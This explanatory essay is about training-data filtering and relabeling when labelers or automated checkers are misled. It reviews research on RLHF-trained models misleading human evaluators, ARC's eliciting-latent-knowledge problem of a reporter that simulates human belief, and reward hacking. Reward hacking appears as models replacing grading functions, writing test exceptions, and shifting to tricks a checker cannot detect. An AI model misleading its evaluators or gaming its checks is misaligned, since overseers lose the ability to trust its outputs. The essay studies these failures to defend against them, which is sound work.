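The invented dataset of 1,000 labels had 200 traps, and labelers got 70% of the traps right. If they got only 40% right, there would be 80 right trap labels and 120 wrong ones. A learner must choose between the true rule, which gives the correct answer everywhere, and a misleading rule, which follows the feature that fools people. Both rules give the same answers on the 800 easy cases, so only the trap labels can make one rule fit the data better than the other.

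| Treatment | Trap labels that fit the true rule | Trap labels that fit the misleading rule |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80 | 120 |
| Drop all traps | 0 | 0 |
| Good checker (keeps 90% of right labels, 20% of wrong ones) | 72 | 24 |
| Checker fooled by the same traps (keeps 90% of both) | 72 | 108 |

Without a filter, the misleading rule fits 40 more labels than the true one. If each rule gives its own answer a probability of 90%, each of those labels multiplies the odds in favor of the misleading rule by 9. A learner would need prior odds of about 10³⁸ to 1 in favor of the true rule to still choose it. Dropping the traps removes this evidence, so the choice depends on the learner's prior, which favors whichever rule its design and earlier training make easier to learn.

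Wrong labels on the traps initially outnumber right ones 3 to 2, so a checker puts right labels in the majority only if it keeps them at more than 1.5 times the rate of wrong ones. The good checker does so easily, but the fooled one leaves the ratio unchanged. If the fooled checker is used only on the traps, the share of right labels in the whole dataset still rises from 86.4% to 87.3%, but only because fewer trap labels remain.

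Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured an evaluator accuracy close to 40% in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to answer questions about long passages, with a reward model that imitated human judgments. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, and could see the model's answer and its argument. They were wrong 42.9% of the time before this training and 58.5% after it, which is worse than chance, although the model's own accuracy barely changed.

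On the reading task, with a reward model trained on public chatbot comparisons, the evaluators' error rate rose from 40.8% before the model's training to 48.2% after it. On programming problems, where they had ten minutes, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Reduced effort doesn't explain the increase. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's answers and wrote slightly more tests.

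Reinforcement learning can create situations that mislead labelers where there were few before, because it rewards whatever labelers approve, including wrong answers that look right. A model that Wen and colleagues trained with correct grades misled people far less often when it was wrong. The experiments used 7-billion-parameter models and short time limits, so the error rates may not apply to other models or to more careful judges.

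### Reporting the truth or what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argues that only the situations most likely to mislead people can distinguish an honest model from one that repeats human beliefs.

In ARC's main example, an AI system controls the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. For each plan it considers, the system predicts what a camera will show, and people judge whether the predicted video looks good. The video would look fine even if the plan replaced the diamond with a convincing fake or tampered with the camera. But to predict that video correctly, the system must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations. ARC wants to train an additional part, the reporter, to use this information when someone asks whether the diamond is still in the room.

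The obvious method is to train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to judge with confidence. Two very different reporters would do equally well on these situations. The direct translator answers from the system's representation of the room, while the human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan. Their answers match wherever people judge correctly. If a thief has left a perfect fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

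Adding the fake diamond to the training data makes matters worse if an ordinary observer labels it, because the observer labels it "safe" and only the human simulator predicts that label. Leaving it out is a situation filter, and both reporters then fit the training data equally well. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, compares the outcome to a coin flip, since nothing in the training favors telling the truth over saying what the questioner believes.

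ARC considers several solutions and looks for a counterexample to each. In one, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. Observers who think of only three others will miss it, but the operator's label will be right. Training on these labels would penalize a reporter that imitates the observers, but not one that imitates a more thorough person who checks for all hundred. That reporter would still fail if the AI exploited a fact about transistors that no person knows.

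AI assistants could help people understand more and so label more situations correctly. ARC objects that explaining the system's knowledge to people may take much more computation than the system needed to acquire it. In that case, people would still be unable to understand some of it.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. The reasoning is that a human simulator's answers depend only on what a person could see. ARC replies that a human simulator could use the internal state to pick randomly among the possibilities a person considers plausible, so its answers would vary more without being more honest.

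ARC rejects a method if any plausible scenario defeats it, however unlikely, because it wants methods that would still work for systems much more capable than people. Its counterexamples therefore do not establish that real models become human simulators. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy cases would answer harder ones honestly. Experiments on easy-to-hard transfer offer some support for this, but people already knew the answers to the hard questions.

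ARC is also more optimistic about wrong labels than about the tie. Any systematic error favors the human simulator, which can copy it, and ARC's report mentions that the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects this to be a serious problem for sufficiently powerful AI. ARC thinks a developer could reduce such errors enough. The developer could count an answer as wrong only when a person is sure that some alternative is better. An AI critic could point out how a label might be mistaken, and the labeler could then decline to judge. The developer could also search for the few examples that most influence how the reporter behaves in confusing situations, and drop them or relabel them more carefully. ARC estimates that if 10,000 examples are enough to learn the honest reporter, training can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000.

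### Questions that people write to fool a model

Adversarial data collection asks people to write questions that a model will get wrong. The writer usually knows the answer, so the label should be reliable even when the question misleads the model.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested whether such questions make good training data. They randomly assigned paid workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages, either in the ordinary way or with a 15-cent bonus for each question that a language model answered incorrectly. They then built three training sets with the same number of questions on each passage. The first contained only questions that had fooled the model, the second a random sample of the questions written by workers trying to fool it, and the third a random sample of the ordinary questions.

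The table shows how often RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, gave exactly the right answer after training on about 11,300 questions of each kind. Other people wrote the questions in the adversarial test to fool RoBERTa. DROP is a reading test whose writers also had to fool a model. BioASQ, NewsQA and TriviaQA cover biomedicine, news and trivia.

| Training questions | Adversarial test | DROP | BioASQ | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
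|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled the model | 21.9% | 34.1% | 35.6% | 33.8% | 37.0% |
| Random, writers trying to fool it | 21.3% | 38.1% | 40.4% | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| Ordinary | 12.8% | 24.4% | 41.3% | 44.0% | 47.0% |

Training on adversarial questions helped on tests made in a similar way and hurt on most others. BERT, an older model, did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside tests when trained on ordinary questions. On most tests, training only on the questions that had fooled the model gave worse results than training on a random selection from the same writers.

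One possible reason is that selecting questions that fooled the model could also select questions with wrong recorded answers. A question counted as fooling the model if the model's answer overlapped too little with the writer's, even if the writer's answer was wrong. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check about a fifth of the questions and discarded all the work of careless writers, but some errors probably remained.

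The bonus also changed what people asked about. In samples of equal size, 148 of the ordinary writers' questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the questions that fooled BERT, presumably because BERT was good at dates. A model trained only on the questions that fooled BERT would get little practice with dates.

Mixing the adversarial questions with a larger ordinary dataset reduced the damage. When 23,100 existing questions were added to each training set, RoBERTa scored 24.6% on the adversarial test after training with the random adversarial set and 16.1% after training with the newly written ordinary set. The adversarial mixture also scored higher on BioASQ (45.7% to 43.1%) but still scored lower on NewsQA (41.6% to 44.2%). Well-labeled adversarial questions are therefore more useful when they are added to ordinary data than when they replace it.

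### When every answer is right

A model can learn unwanted behavior even from data filtered to keep only correct answers. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, an experiment from 2025, used simple programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, a program had to make an exception for the wrong case. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that required such an exception, and 28% of its answers contained one.

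The researchers then sampled ten answers to each problem, kept honest ones, and checked them with a language model and by hand. This left 146 examples, which they used to train the same model without the instruction. On new problems from the same source, the trained model made special exceptions significantly more often than it had before training. When they left the instruction in during training, the rate fell.

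The filter had judged only the final programs, but the training examples also included the model's reasoning. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test case was wrong. The model had produced this reasoning when given the instruction, but training paired it with situations that lacked the instruction, where such reasoning would normally be less common. The model therefore learned to reason about passing the tests even without the instruction.

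This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by training on the programs without the reasoning. They also studied only one kind of programming task. When they trained other models on the same examples, GPT-4o made special exceptions more often, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had already made them often, did so less. But every model made them more often when the researchers removed the instruction than when they left it in. The result is mainly a warning for developers who generate examples with one prompt and train on them with another. The researchers think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat on tests today.

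### Repairing tasks or removing answers

In reinforcement learning, the labeler is often a program, and some tasks mislead it into rewarding an answer that doesn't do what the developer wanted. Exploiting such a flaw is called reward hacking. The developer can change the situation by dropping or repairing the task, or can keep the task and remove the answers that exploit the flaw.

*Steering RL Training* compares repairing flawed tasks with filtering answers. The researchers used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a flaw that let the model replace the function that graded it. The model found the flaw within about 100 steps and then exploited it in 79% of its answers on test problems. When the researchers fixed the flaw and trained on the same problems, the model almost never tried to replace the function.

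The researchers also left the flaw open and used a perfect checker to exclude every answer that exploited it from the training updates. The exploitation rate was only 0.9%, and the model solved significantly more ordinary problems than the one trained on repaired tasks. They could not explain the improvement, but it means discarding flawed tasks is not always necessary if the checker is good enough.

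Even the perfect checker removed only answers that needed the flaw to pass, so a correct program that also replaced the grading function stayed in the data, and such programs became more common. A penalty worked slightly better than removal because it trained the model to avoid exploiting answers, whereas removal only stopped the model from learning from them.

Imperfect checkers prevented exploitation less reliably. When the checker was a language model, whose accuracy fell to about 50% during training, removing the answers it flagged failed to prevent widespread exploitation in two of three runs. When a checker removed too many harmless answers, the few exploiting answers it missed had more influence on each update. Across all checkers, exploitation rose above 20% in four runs with removal and one with penalties, but penalties from inaccurate checkers did more damage to the model's programming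 ability.

When a checker always misses the same kind of answer, penalizing the answers it detects can teach a model to give the kind it misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows this in one of its small test tasks, where a model answers questions such as what color a banana is. Correct answers earn a reward, and the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite" earn an unintended bonus. The checker detects all of these words except "indeed". When the researchers penalized the answers it detected, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently.

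In six tasks of this sort, the models continued to exploit the reward whether the detected answers were penalized or filtered out, almost always in ways the checker could not detect. In a fixed dataset, such a checker leaves the undetected errors unchanged. In reinforcement learning, those errors can multiply, because the model learns from the answers the checker let through and then produces the next batch of data.

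The same thing happened with an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles. After training with a penalty, it stopped using the trick that the checker could detect but used another trick in about 26% of its answers. A developer who relied on that checker would have seen no exploitation. Ward and colleagues chose tasks in which penalties have this effect, so their results don't show how common it is in practice.

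Their alternative is to keep the detected answers but let them update only added parameters, which the developer deletes after training. In the arithmetic puzzles, this reduced exploitation of every kind to nearly zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than it had before. On longer programming tasks, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on perfectly filtered examples still exploited flaws in about 30% of tasks when told to, as often as it had before training. The same model trained with the added parameters never exploited flaws when told to. Each figure comes from a single run, but the comparison illustrates that removing bad examples doesn't teach a model to avoid the behavior they contained.

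### Evidence for dropping flawed tasks

Dropping flawed tasks can improve results considerably. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) examined a public collection of about 15,000 computer tasks for training AI agents and found that more than 60% had at least one fault, such as a weak grader or a mismatch between the instructions and the tests. They removed the faulty tasks, then any that GPT-5.4 failed twice, which left about 3,500.

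For models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the average improvement from reinforcement learning was 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another when they trained on this smaller set instead of the full collection. The second filtering step also removed tasks that were sound but very hard, so some of the gain may come from easier training. The scores for the full collection came from its creators, who used a slightly different computing setup.

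A filter can remove misleading tasks and still keep hard ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a selection that reduced several million tasks to nearly one million of the hardest, while excluding tasks with missing instructions and tasks with graders that a model could exploit. The team also removed tasks when a training run revealed a new exploit.

Other teams repair the tasks. *Avalon-M1* (2026) made 305 corrections to 114 collections of tasks during one training run. One collection revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another kept a copy of the correct solution where the model could find it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) deleted later versions of the code that contained the answers and used a separate AI agent to search for remaining flaws. It also turned earlier cases of reward hacking into training examples and found that this improved the model's behavior. *IQuest-Q1*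 (2026) both repairs tasks and checks answers, and it excludes the answers it confirms as hacking.

### Excluding traps or relabeling them

When people supply the labels, the equivalent of repairing a task is to have someone relabel it with more time, better tools or more expertise. Wen and colleagues had reliable answers for their reading questions because three to five people had judged each one without a time limit. They describe this kind of labeling as too expensive for training at scale, but a developer may not need it for every trap.

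Suppose experts who are right 95% of the time relabel a random sample of the 200 traps. If the developer keeps the original labels on the rest, the experts have to relabel 37 traps before the true rule fits more labels than the misleading one. If the developer drops the rest, relabeling ten is enough, since about nine or ten of the new labels will be right. With 20 relabeled traps, about 91 labels are right and 109 are wrong if the developer keeps the rest, compared with about 19 right and 1 wrong if the developer drops them.

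Excluding traps until a better judge is available is therefore reasonable when most labelers get them wrong, especially if the developer stores the situations for later. If most labelers get them right, the unfiltered labels already favor the true rule, and excluding the traps is a mistake. A developer could check by having experts relabel 100 of the traps, which would measure the original labelers' accuracy to within about 10 percentage points. In the example, those 100 new labels would also be more than enough to make the labels favor the true rule, even if the other 100 traps kept their old labels.

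Relabeling by experts helps only if they don't make the same mistakes as the original labelers. If only 40% of the experts' labels are right, relabeling changes nothing, and their agreement with the first group could be mistaken for confirmation. More time helps a labeler who overlooked a passage, but not one who lacks the knowledge to see the problem. Tools can fail in the same way if they rely on the information that misled the labeler, as a second camera would if it also pointed at the fake diamond.

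ARC's transistor counterexample shows a further limit on what labels can do. When experts correctly label situations that mislead ordinary labelers, a model that imitates ordinary labelers fits those labels poorly, but a model that imitates the experts fits them perfectly. A developer has no labels that could distinguish this second model from an honest one in situations that mislead the experts too.
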